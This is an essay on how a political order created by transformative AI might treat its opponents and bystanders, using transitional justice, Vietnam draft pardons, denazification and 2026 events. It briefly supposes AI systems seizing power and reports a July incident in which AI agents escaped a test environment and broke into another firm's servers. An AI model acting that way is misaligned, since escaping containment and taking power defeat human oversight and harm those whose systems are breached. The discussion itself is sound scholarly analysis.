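# How a political order created by advanced AI should treat those who opposed it or stood aside

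## The question and the parties to it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives, some people, firms or states, or perhaps the AI systems themselves, could end up with far more power than everyone else. The newly powerful would then have to decide how to treat the people who had tried to prevent that outcome, and the much larger number who had paid it no attention. They could punish these people, exclude them from public office or the new wealth, forgive them, or treat them like everybody else. The question is which of these they may rightly do, and to whom.

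For centuries, the winners of revolutions and civil wars have had to decide how to treat those who opposed them or stood aside. If advanced AI created the new order, the gap between the winners and everyone else would be larger than before and would have opened faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the research effort of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year around the time it matches the human effort, which grows by about 4% a year. They expect this to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people and their institutions continue at their old pace. At that rate, twenty years' worth of technological change would take place during a two-year commission of inquiry.

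In this report, "the new order" means whatever arrangement of power follows transformative AI. The builders are the people, firms and states that developed the technology or backed its development. Opponents are people, groups or states that tried to stop, slow or defeat the builders, by any means from argument to violence. Bystanders neither helped nor opposed the builders, whether from ignorance, indifference or choice.

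This definition of "opponent" covers a professor who signs an open letter, a legislature that passes a licensing law, a rival state that sabotages a laboratory's power supply, and a man who attacks an engineer. The word implies no fault. It depends on what people did, not what they thought, so someone who dreads AI but does nothing about it is a bystander.

The boundaries of these groups are unclear, most of all for people whose only involvement is financial. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began selling shares to the public on November 19, 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors who bought those shares backed the development of AI with their money. If a pension fund bought some, its members also backed it, though they didn't choose to and quite possibly didn't know. It would be odd to call them builders, but a new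 order that meant to reward builders would have to justify excluding them.

### Who would decide

The new order could take at least four forms, and the treatment of opponents would be in different hands in each.

Elected governments might keep power, regulating and taxing the AI companies. Legislatures and courts, working under constitutions that predate advanced AI, would then decide how to treat those who opposed the change or stood aside, and the opponents would have votes. If most voters had disliked the change, the people who built the AI might need protection, rather than its opponents.

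One state or one firm might dominate instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligent AI, among the dangers of the period. The leaders of that state or firm would decide how to treat those who had opposed them or stood aside, and law would bind them only as far as they let it. A state has courts and some practice in granting pardons, though many of its opponents would be foreigners who had never owed it obedience. A company has no criminal law, and its ordinary sanctions are dismissal and refusal of service. Those would be severe for a population that depended on a single company's systems for its income and medicine.

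A coalition of states or firms could share power under a treaty or some looser bargain. Its members would decide among themselves how to treat those who had opposed the new order or stood aside. Some members would probably have been opponents until late in the process, and they could demand immunity for their own people as a condition of joining. A protest group, or a small country outside the bargain, would have no one to represent it in the negotiations.

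Finally, AI systems might govern, either because they had seized power or because people had handed it to them. The systems would decide, but their decisions would depend heavily on the goals that developers had trained into them, on purpose or by accident. Developers might therefore make part of the choice years earlier, when nobody thought of it as a choice about opponents.

These forms can mix, and one can turn into another, as when a coalition shrinks to its strongest member. Under a dominant state or firm, and to a large extent under a coalition, the judges would also be parties to the dispute. A lead big enough to overpower all rivals might make such judges more lenient, because they would have little to fear, or less lenient, because they would answer to no one.

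### Transitional justice and the limits of the comparison

The closest established practice is transitional justice, the measures a society uses to deal with past wrongs after a dictatorship or a war. It has four main instruments. In a trial, a court decides whether a particular person committed a particular crime and sets the sentence. Lustration screens people for their role under a former regime and bars some of them from public posts. An amnesty legally bars prosecution for a class of past offences, with or without conditions. A truth commission is a temporary official body that investigates and reports on a pattern of past abuses.

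Much of what scholars know about these instruments comes from Eastern Europe after 1989 and South Africa after 1994. The people under scrutiny there had mostly held power and abused it. They were secret policemen and their informers, party officials, ministers, officers who had tortured detainees. (South Africa's commission also heard members of the movements that had fought apartheid, so the pattern has exceptions.)

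Unlike the former officials, most opponents of AI hold little power and oppose it through lawful acts such as voting, petitioning, marching and publishing. A retired teacher who collects signatures against a data center has no office to lose and no secret file to open. If anyone comes to resemble the former officials, it will more likely be an AI builder who broke the law on the way to power, and builders running a new order would be reluctant to investigate that.

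So the closer precedents are often found in how victors treated the losing side, which has varied enormously. The American revolutionaries confiscated the estates of many Loyalists, the colonists who had sided with Britain. The United States had pardoned the Confederates by the end of 1868, less than four years after their surrender. Franco's government in Spain shot or imprisoned its defeated opponents by the tens of thousands after 1939. In all these cases the losers had to answer for the side they had taken, as an opponent of AI would.

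Even this comparison is inexact. Many of the losers had served in armies, and the winners had some reason to fear that they would fight again, a threat that people who sign a petition don't pose. No published work appears to compare the opponents of AI with either the fallen officials or the defeated armies, so both comparisons are inferences, and their usefulness depends on how similar the cases are on the point at issue.

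### Opposition and indifference in late 2026

Both groups already exist and are large. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided on local measures about data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. CNBC counted 41 measures (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and Fortune counted 45 (cited in Political Wire, *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers*, 2026). By either count, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people.

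Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported that 77% of voters across the ballot measures rejected data center development, and that citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures. Ohio had 21 of them. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, five Ohio towns approved outright bans and four more banned sites that use over 25 megawatts. Trapnell also cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

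It is less clear what these voters were opposing. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land. An organizer who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. Environmental groups in Black neighbourhoods had been fighting the same battle over pollution for years, and data centers also serve streaming and social media. Someone who votes against a higher electricity bill slows the builders down without necessarily having a view about AI. By effect that voter is an opponent; by intention, perhaps not. A new order that went looking for its enemies in the returns would sweep up a great many people who had never given superintelligence a thought. (The 77% is also a figure for places that had a measure on the ballot, which are not a sample of the country.)

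A much smaller group opposes one builder, Anthropic, by name. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), timed for the eve of the share sale. The statement objects that Anthropic warns of the dangers of AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of a reckless attempt to gather power. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

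The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accurately describes the signers as a "rare coalition". They include Holly Elmore and Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, a movement that demands a pause in AI development. They also include Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the AI developer xAI and now runs another AI company, and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who advocates building AI faster. Both men can reasonably be called builders. They signed against one company's conduct, not against transformative AI, and a tribunal that sorted people into builders and opponents would have to count them as both.

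Unease about AI extends far beyond the people who sign statements or campaign against it. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 25% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that majorities in both parties thought it too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

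Sixty-four percent of American adults is about 170 million people. Few of them can have done more to slow AI than vote, if that, so most of them are bystanders by conduct. A rule that assumed bystanders did not care would be wrong about most of this group.

Other bystanders have not heard about AI. When the Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about it, the median shares were 34% for "a lot", 47% for "a little" and 14% for nothing at all. In India and Kenya, fewer than half had heard even a little. India has roughly a billion adults, so hundreds of millions of people there could not have taken a side. These figures are probably somewhat out of date, since *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) reports growing awareness in a later survey of 37 countries. Young people, men and the better educated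 were the most likely to have heard a lot, so any penalty for inattention would fall disproportionately on women, the old and people with little schooling.

### What others have proposed

Almost nobody has written about how a new order should treat people who opposed it or stood aside. Little has been written even about what a good society after superintelligence would look like. The philosopher Will MacAskill opens his Forethought essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, by complaining that almost no one has offered a positive vision, then lists the exceptions. They include Nick Bostrom's work on how life could have meaning once nobody needs to work, and Robert Nozick's older idea of many communities that people may leave as they wish. As MacAskill describes them, none deals with former opponents. Eric Drexler's "Paretopia" comes closest. Drexler argues that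 AI could create so much wealth that most people should care far more about getting some share than about getting a bigger one. MacAskill does not draw this conclusion in the essay, but if Drexler is right, the new order's builders would give up little by including the people who had fought them.

In July 2025, researchers held a workshop on civilization after human-level AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises thirteen talks, none of which addressed how a political order created by advanced AI should treat those who opposed it or stood aside. Two talks were on related subjects. Richard Ngo spoke about healthy relations between very unequal beings, with parents and children as the model, and Fazl Barez spoke about which AI capabilities help citizens and which help states. Duvenaud, one of the organizers, said afterwards that there was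 "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". Outside academic work, the question comes up in some blog posts and in a notorious internet thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew of it and did not help to build it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the rapid phase begins. They do not discuss opponents, but terms for opponents may well need to be settled early too, because builders have more reason to offer good terms while they still need other people's consent.

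## Which kinds of opposition could count as wrongdoing

A professor who signs an open letter and a man who attacks an engineer are both opponents, so a new order that wanted to punish opponents would need a way to tell them apart. It matters whether the act was lawful at the time, whether it wronged anybody, and what the person could have known then. Wronging someone takes more than harming them. A baker who opens a shop across the road from another harms the older business but doesn't wrong it, because nobody has a right to keep their customers.

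### From argument to armed attack

Argument and voting are the easiest case. Both are lawful in any democracy, and builders have no right to win a debate or a ballot. A town that votes down a data center costs the developer money without wronging it. Laws against criticism in some states don't give anyone a moral claim never to be contradicted. The voters and the people who disagreed with them were mostly guessing about what AI would do.

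Lobbying and lawsuits put more pressure on builders, but officials and judges make the decisions. If a court halts a power plant because its permit was defective, the plaintiff has only held the builder to the law. Bribing a legislator or suing on evidence one knows to be false is wrong, but courts can already penalize both.

Almost nobody is obliged to work for an AI company or buy its products. An engineer who turns down a job at one, or an illustrator who refuses to use an image generator, is within their rights. Duties to other people can sometimes make refusal wrong. If AI diagnosis became clearly more accurate than a doctor's own, a doctor who refused to use it might wrong patients, and could know this from published trials. A medical board could deal with that case without asking what the doctor thought of AI.

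Many countries protect strikes over pay but not over politics, and a walkout by data-center electricians against superintelligence would be political. People who block a gate usually commit trespass or obstruction. They also wrong whoever needed to get through, slightly if it was a delivery driver and gravely if it was an ambulance. They nearly always know they are breaking the law, and some do it openly and pay the fine. A new order could fairly collect that fine, but raising it afterwards would be retroactive punishment, which human rights treaties forbid.

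An employee who leaks documents in breach of contract has broken a promise, so the employer has a real complaint. Its seriousness depends on what was leaked and to whom. Many countries protect an employee who takes evidence of a concealed accident to a regulator, but hardly any would protect one who gave a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to a rival firm, even though the same confidentiality clause may cover both. Leakers also tend to know more than other opponents. A safety researcher may have seen the test results, while a voter had to guess at the risks, so the researcher's mistakes are harder to excuse and their warnings more valuable.

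Sabotage and violence are crimes almost everywhere, and they wrong the people they injure regardless of what AI later does. The attacker knows this at the time, without having to predict how AI will turn out. The usual defence is necessity, the claim that breaking the law prevented something worse. Courts generally accept it only if the danger was imminent and there was no lawful alternative. Someone who burns down a laboratory in a country with courts and elections, to prevent a catastrophe expected some years later, meets neither condition.

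*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay posted online in 2023, puts even violent opposition in a more sympathetic light. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) The essay argues that a company gambling with everyone's lives is already an aggressor, even if the result is good. It compares the company to someone who drugs a short-sighted stranger in an alley and corrects their eyesight with a laser, which is an assault even if the stranger sees better afterwards. The author also imagines a builder who, before switching on an AI that works exactly as intended, has to let all eight billion people file past, each with a gun and a promise of impunity. The author guesses that the builder would be dead before the hundredth person.

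This is mostly a prediction of what frightened people and states will do, and it doesn't justify any private person in doing it. One commenter objected that industrialization also changed everyone's life without their consent, and that calling such changes aggression supplies "an almost fully general pretense for preemptive war". That objection seems right against the general principle, but it is weaker when the builder admits that its product might kill everyone.

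A rival state that attacked an AI laboratory would break the United Nations Charter, which allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to forestall a nuclear weapon, the Council unanimously condemned the raid. A state about to fall permanently behind in AI could argue that it had to attack now because it might never be able to resist later, but existing law does not recognise that argument. Responsibility would fall on the few people who ordered the attack. Soldiers commit no crime by fighting within the laws of war, and most of the country's citizens would be bystanders.

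Ordinary law can deal with bribery, fraud, some leaks, obstruction, sabotage and violence. The new order would need a special argument to blame the much larger number of peaceful, lawful opponents.

### The charge that delay kills

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, has offered one. In a manifesto of October 2023, quoted in Fortune (2023), Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths which the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Spelled out, the charge runs like this:

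1. Opponents slowed the development of AI.
2. Because AI came later, cures came later.
3. People died whom earlier cures would have saved.
4. Opponents could foresee these deaths.
5. People who foreseeably cause deaths, without adequate reason, are to blame for them.
6. So the opponents are to blame, however peaceful they were.

About 60 million people die each year. If mature medical AI would prevent half of those deaths, each month of delay would lead to 2.5 million deaths. If ten million voters and campaigners together caused a one-month delay, that would be one death for every four of them. Anyone who accepts these figures can't dismiss the charge of wrongdoing by pointing out how little each person did.

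It is much less clear that opponents caused the delay. A ban in one Ohio town may only move a data center to the next county. A sceptical commentary in Fortune, a day after the first article, asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Andreessen's side can answer that chatbots and drug discovery use the same general models and computers, so slowing one slows the other. But a cure also needs clinical trials, factories and someone to pay for it, and builders who used their computers to sell advertising would have delayed it too.

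Foresight is a bigger problem for the charge. Opponents had heard promises of cures, but also warnings, some from the people building AI, that it might kill everyone. With a little over eight billion people alive, a month's delay that leads to 2.5 million deaths saves as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about one in 3,300. An opponent who reasonably thought delay would lower the risk by more than that was trying to save lives on balance. It's debatable whether a month of protest lowers the risk by anything like that much, and delay could even raise it by giving a more careless developer the lead. Still, a sensible person could have either supported or opposed delay.

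The length of the delay also matters. Another comment on the 2023 essay argues that small governance improvements could easily offset the harm of a six-month slowdown, while a ten-year slowdown would have to prevent catastrophic or irreversible harms to be justified. By the figures above, a six-month delay would mean 15 million deaths, so "easily" looks too strong. But a longer delay still needs a stronger justification, so someone who campaigned for a permanent ban would have more to answer for than someone who wanted a short pause.

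Dissent is worth having even when it turns out to be wrong. Critics find faults that builders miss, and builders who expect criticism test more carefully, so opponents may be partly responsible for a safe outcome. If a new order punished people whose fears did not come true, others would keep quiet next time, including those with good reason to be afraid.

Peaceful opponents also work through other people's free choices. A campaigner persuades voters, who elect a legislator, who votes for a moratorium. Courts often hold that another person's free and informed decision breaks the chain of causation between an act and a harm. "Murder" is also the wrong word because the campaigner hasn't killed anyone. The campaigner is more like a man who stops a lifeboat from being launched. That can be a terrible thing to do, but not if he had good reason to think the boat would explode.

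The best reply to these objections is the case of deliberate deception. Suppose a campaign group knew that a medical AI was safe, but forged evidence that it had killed patients and so persuaded a legislature to ban it. The group can't claim it was uncertain, because it knew the truth. Forged evidence does not help anyone find real faults. And the legislators' choice was not informed, so the forgers are responsible for it. A loose precedent is the 2006 ruling in which a US federal court held the large cigarette companies liable for decades of fraud about the dangers of smoking, although smokers had chosen to smoke.

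A prosecutor would have to show that the accused knowingly made a false claim, that the claim changed a decision, and that the decision led to deaths. Sincere alarmists would not be guilty, even if they exaggerated wildly. The same rule would cover a builder who hid a failed safety test to get a product approved, and a new order that applied it only to opponents would be hard to take seriously.

### Why the winner's success proves little

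The charge requires judges to work out what opponents could have known, and people are bad at this once they know how things ended. Outcome bias leads people to rate a decision more highly because it turned out well, even when they learn nothing about the decision from the result. Hindsight bias leads people who know what happened to think it had been likely all along.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. In both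 versions, they had all the relevant information the physician had. Across the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, even though the versions were spaced well apart.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's conventions. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. Only 44 participants thought the outcome should not count, and even they rated the successful decision higher, by 0.64. Most of the others thought it should count, which is worrying if people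 like them are to judge opponents. Both findings come from medical stories, though, and political judgments might differ.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, describes the standard experiment on hindsight bias. Students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Groups given false endings also rated those endings more likely. Across four such stories, reporting an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts students considered important. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution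 after early defeats.

In a second experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they overestimated what they would have known. The entry for this study in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when all the comparisons were pooled. So outcome bias is the safer finding to rely on. Judgments about obscure colonial wars may also be a poor guide to how people remember an upheaval they lived through.

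Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a good result can be a sign that the decision maker knew something the judge does not. If AI turned out well, perhaps the builders had private grounds for confidence, such as unpublished safety tests. But that is evidence only about the builders, since the opponents hadn't seen the tests. If the builders kept the tests secret, the opponents had more excuse for being afraid.

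A good outcome is also weak evidence about who judged the risk correctly. Suppose opponents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and builders put it at 1%. Things would go well 90% of the time if the opponents were right and 99% if the builders were. A judge who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should end up only about 52% confident in the builders' estimate. The same calculation would count far more heavily against someone who had been 95% sure of catastrophe, but a bad forecast is still not an offence. Also, if AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold a hearing and find that the opponents were right.

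### Draft resisters after Vietnam

The United States has already had to decide how to treat the large number of men who resisted the draft on principle during the Vietnam War. Unlike most opponents of AI, they had plainly broken the law. The authorities accused about 210,000 men of draft offences, and courts convicted fewer than 9,000 of them. Thousands of others went to Canada.

On September 16, 1974, eight days after pardoning Richard Nixon, President Gerald Ford offered conditional clemency for draft evasion and desertion committed between August 1964 and March 1973. Fugitives had to surrender, pledge allegiance and do up to two years of public service work. A board reviewed the cases of people whom courts or the military had already punished. The offer excluded men who faced certain other charges and foreigners who had left the country to escape service. Deserters who completed the programme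 received a "clemency discharge", which carried no veterans' benefits. About 22,000 of the roughly 113,000 eligible people, or 19%, applied before the deadline, including about 700 of the 4,500 draft evaders who had not yet stood trial.

President Jimmy Carter dropped the conditions on January 21, 1977, his first full day in office. He pardoned draft-law violators from the same period, convicted or not, without requiring an oath or work. The pardon has no take-up rate to compare with Ford's, because it also covered men who never came forward. It excluded anyone whose offence involved force or violence, and employees of the draft system who had broken the law in their jobs. It also excluded deserters, who were generally poorer and less educated than the men who had avoided induction, though they got a case-by-case review of their discharges later that year. During the campaign, Carter had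 told an audience of veterans that an amnesty would mean the resisters had been right, while a pardon forgave them whether they were right or wrong.

Few people took up Ford's clemency offer, probably for several reasons. Some never heard of it, and a clemency discharge was not worth much. But many resisters thought the war was the crime, and saw alternative service as an admission of guilt. Opponents of AI might well react the same way to a pardon that required an apology.

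Carter's 1977 pardon of Vietnam draft evaders excluded offences involving violence but covered men who had knowingly broken a law already in force. It would be strange for a new order to treat someone who broke no law and merely refused to work on AI more harshly than those men. One weakness of the comparison is that Carter acted after the war and the draft had ended, and the United States had not won. A victorious new order would be forgiving people who had tried to stop it from existing.

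### How critics and refusers fare now

Today's disputes involve jobs and contracts rather than prison. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), but it gave few details.

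The researchers give a different account. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but he says that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another firm, Hugging Face. The three also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

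If OpenAI's account is correct, this was a breach of confidence, for which dismissal is an ordinary penalty, but the researchers' account implies that the company punished dissent and called it something else. The policies and the messages to METR would largely settle which account is correct, but outsiders have not seen them.

In the other dispute, the party that refused was itself an AI developer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In the negotiations that followed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters designating it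 a supply chain risk. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that each letter relied on a different statute, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the two supply chain risk designations, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and calling the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it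 from performing national-security functions. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not depending on a supplier that might switch off or alter a product during an operation. Anthropic would have had little to complain about if the Pentagon had only switched suppliers, but the designation also bars defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Because the appeals court asked whether the government's fear was reasonable, the government did not have to prove that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. A new political order could use the same method to restrict people who refuse to cooperate with it, treating them as security risks without proving a charge against them. Such measures can also discourage people who are not their targets. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*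 suggests that other contractors may now be more careful about making their disputes with the Pentagon public.

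## Bystanders and the argument for punishing those who did not help

A case against bystanders has to rest on something they failed to do. If the builders ran the new order, they would probably complain that bystanders did not help to create it, while people harmed by the new order might complain that bystanders did not try to stop it. Either complaint is justified only if bystanders had a duty to act, and whether someone had such a duty depends a good deal on why they did nothing.

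### Four reasons for doing nothing

Ignorance is a common excuse for not helping, and usually a good one. Hundreds of millions of people have barely heard of AI, and nobody can sensibly blame a rice farmer in Bihar for failing to support a laboratory. The excuse is weaker when people keep themselves ignorant on purpose, like a company director who tells her staff not to send her the safety reports. But to deserve blame, a bystander would also need to have known what would help, and in 2026 people who study AI full time disagree about whether to build it faster, build it more slowly or leave it alone.

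Inability excuses people too. Around 403 BCE, Athens emerged from a civil war between democrats and a group of oligarchs called the Thirty. A rich citizen named Philon had spent the war across the border in Oropus, and afterwards he sought a seat on the city's council. In the speech against him, Lysias's *Against Philon, On his Scrutiny* (translated 1930), a serving councillor argues that people kept away by misfortune deserve indulgence, but that Philon was fit, had money and stayed away by choice. The councillor also accuses Philon of robbing old people in the countryside, which seems a better reason to reject him. By this test, most of the world could plead inability over AI, because most people have no technical skill, little money and no vote in the countries where AI is built.

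The excuse that helping required too much sacrifice is harder to assess, because many people could have done something. A nurse could have retrained as a machine-learning engineer at forty, but she would have lost her savings and several years' pay, and few moral views would require that of her. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a passer-by must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it means getting muddy clothes. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, but people do disagree once the sacrifice grows or the benefit becomes doubtful, and a bystander to AI had good reason to doubt the benefit. Giving $20 to an AI research group would have cost about as much as cleaning the clothes, but it might have achieved nothing or made matters worse.

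That leaves people who knew, could easily have helped and did not care. Indifference alone does not justify blaming them, because it wronged nobody unless they ought to have helped. If they ought to have, it makes their failure worse. Indifference is also hard to detect, because someone who worries about AI but does nothing looks much like someone who has never thought about it.

### Duties to rescue

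Legal systems differ on whether strangers must help each other. The common law of England and most American states imposes no such duty. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man had allegedly urged a visitor to jump into a trench holding eight to ten feet of water and then let him drown. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that seeing the visitor in danger did not legally oblige the man to rescue him, unless the man was legally responsible for the danger. Other exceptions cover parents and people whose job is to keep watch, such as lifeguards.

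If advanced AI put people at risk, the exception for people who create a danger would place the duty to help first on its builders, not on bystanders.

France makes failure to rescue a crime. Article 223-6 of the penal code sets a maximum of five years in prison and a €75,000 fine for anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril, when they could have done so, or called for help, without risk to themselves or others. The rule dates from 1941, under the Vichy government, and the post-war government kept a version of it in 1945. Its conditions match the four reasons for inaction fairly closely. Someone who did not notice the danger has not deliberately abstained, someone who could not help is exempt, and so is someone who would have had to run a risk. (Expense is a different matter from risk, and a ruined suit would be a poor defence.)

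Even the French rule would not reach an ordinary bystander to AI, because it applies only when the accused could have helped a person in immediate danger there and then. A cancer patient who might have lived if AI had arrived a year earlier was in peril, but nothing her neighbour could have done for AI that week would have saved her. The rule would apply to a technician who learned that a system was about to cause deaths, could have prevented them with a phone call, and did not make the call. He would be guilty whatever he thought about AI, and whether or not the new order approved of him.

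### Jaspers on who may judge

Rescue laws deal with one person at a time. After 1945, the Allies and the Germans faced the question of whether to punish bystanders across a whole population. The philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom the Nazis had forced out of his professorship, lectured on German guilt in Heidelberg in the first winter after the war. He thought that people discussing it confused four kinds of guilt, each with its own judge.

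| Kind of guilt | What it covers | Who may judge | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Provable acts that break clear laws | A court | Punishment |
| Political | The deeds of one's own state | The victor, whom prudence and international law should restrain | Reparation, and loss of political power or rights |
| Moral | One's own acts, including those done under orders | One's own conscience, in conversation with close friends | Penance and renewal |
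| Metaphysical | Failing to do all one could against a crime, even if it was hopeless | God alone | A humbler understanding of oneself |

Under Jaspers's scheme, a man who looked away while the police took his neighbours might carry moral guilt, and metaphysical guilt simply for having survived. But no tribunal may judge him for either, because Jaspers allowed outsiders to charge a person only with crimes and political liability.

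So political liability is the only kind that a victor could impose on bystanders as such, but it is poorly suited to the purpose. It falls on every citizen, including those who fought the regime, so it can't single out the people who stood aside. It also obliges them to pay for damage without finding that any of them did wrong. In Augstein and Jaspers's *The Criminal State and German Responsibility*, a conversation from the 1960s, Jaspers said that everyone in Nazi Germany had been in a position to know that the state was criminal. Most people had not made this clear to themselves, and in most of those cases he spoke of political liability alone. Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of *Der Spiegel*, pointed out how much had lulled them, including foreign treaties, the Olympic Games and churches that urged loyalty, and Jaspers did not dispute it.

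In Jaspers's scheme the victor judges political guilt, which might appeal to the rulers of a new order, but he was describing a fact about defeat and hoped that victors would limit themselves. The German case also began with enormous crimes that bystanders had failed to resist. Builders who complain that people didn't join in can't point to any such crime. If political liability applies to AI at all, it seems to fit the citizens of a country whose builders harmed foreigners. Those citizens might owe compensation for what their government allowed.

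### The followers of denazification

The American occupiers in Germany attempted something close to a judgment on everybody. Their Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism took effect in March 1946, and German tribunals applied it. The text in the Bavarian law gazette, GVBl (1946), required every German over 18 to complete a questionnaire. It set up five groups:

1. Major offenders
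2. Offenders, meaning activists, militarists and profiteers
3. Lesser offenders, on probation
4. Followers
5. Exonerated people

Under denazification, staying out of the Nazi party did not by itself clear anyone. According to *Die Entnazifizierung* (2011), by the German parliament's research service, the accused had to prove they were not implicated, the reverse of ordinary criminal procedure. A similar rule would be hopeless for bystanders to AI, because hardly anyone could prove in 2040 that they had not understood something in 2026.

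A follower, or *Mitläufer*, was typically a party member who had paid dues and done little else, which put him closer to the regime than a bystander. Around 13 million people returned questionnaires. The law covered 3,623,112 people in the American zone, according to the official statistics in GHDI's *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)*. So more than nine million adults filled in the form and heard no more about it, and most of the true bystanders must have been among them.

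Even 3.6 million people were too many for the tribunals. The Americans first amnestied people born after January 1, 1919, then disabled people and anyone with a taxable income of up to 3,630 Reichsmarks a year. In all, amnesties removed about 2.5 million people. The tribunals handled 950,126 cases. They classed about 485,000 people, roughly half, as followers and put only 2.5% in the two most serious categories.

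About a million people across the three western zones were classed as followers. That total is rough because, according to GHDI, the zones counted differently, and the British zone's exonerated group includes many people whom other zones would have called followers.

Most followers in the American zone paid a fine and went back to their jobs, often after a long wait. In July 1948 the French amnestied all ordinary party members in their zone as followers. The label did so little harm that people with far worse records wanted it, and they collected testimonials from neighbours and priests to support their cases. In a system the historian Lutz Niethammer called a "follower factory", many of them were classified as followers at their hearings and could resume their careers.

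Walter Dorn, who advised the American military governor Lucius Clay on denazification, had urged the law's drafters to leave followers out of it, according to *Clays Entnazifizierungsberater 1946/47*. The tribunals took many of the easy cases first, and by the time they reached the serious ones, the Americans wanted to finish. AI systems could clear a backlog like that quickly, but they would have the same sort of evidence, and people would be just as keen to look harmless.

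### Solon's law against neutrality

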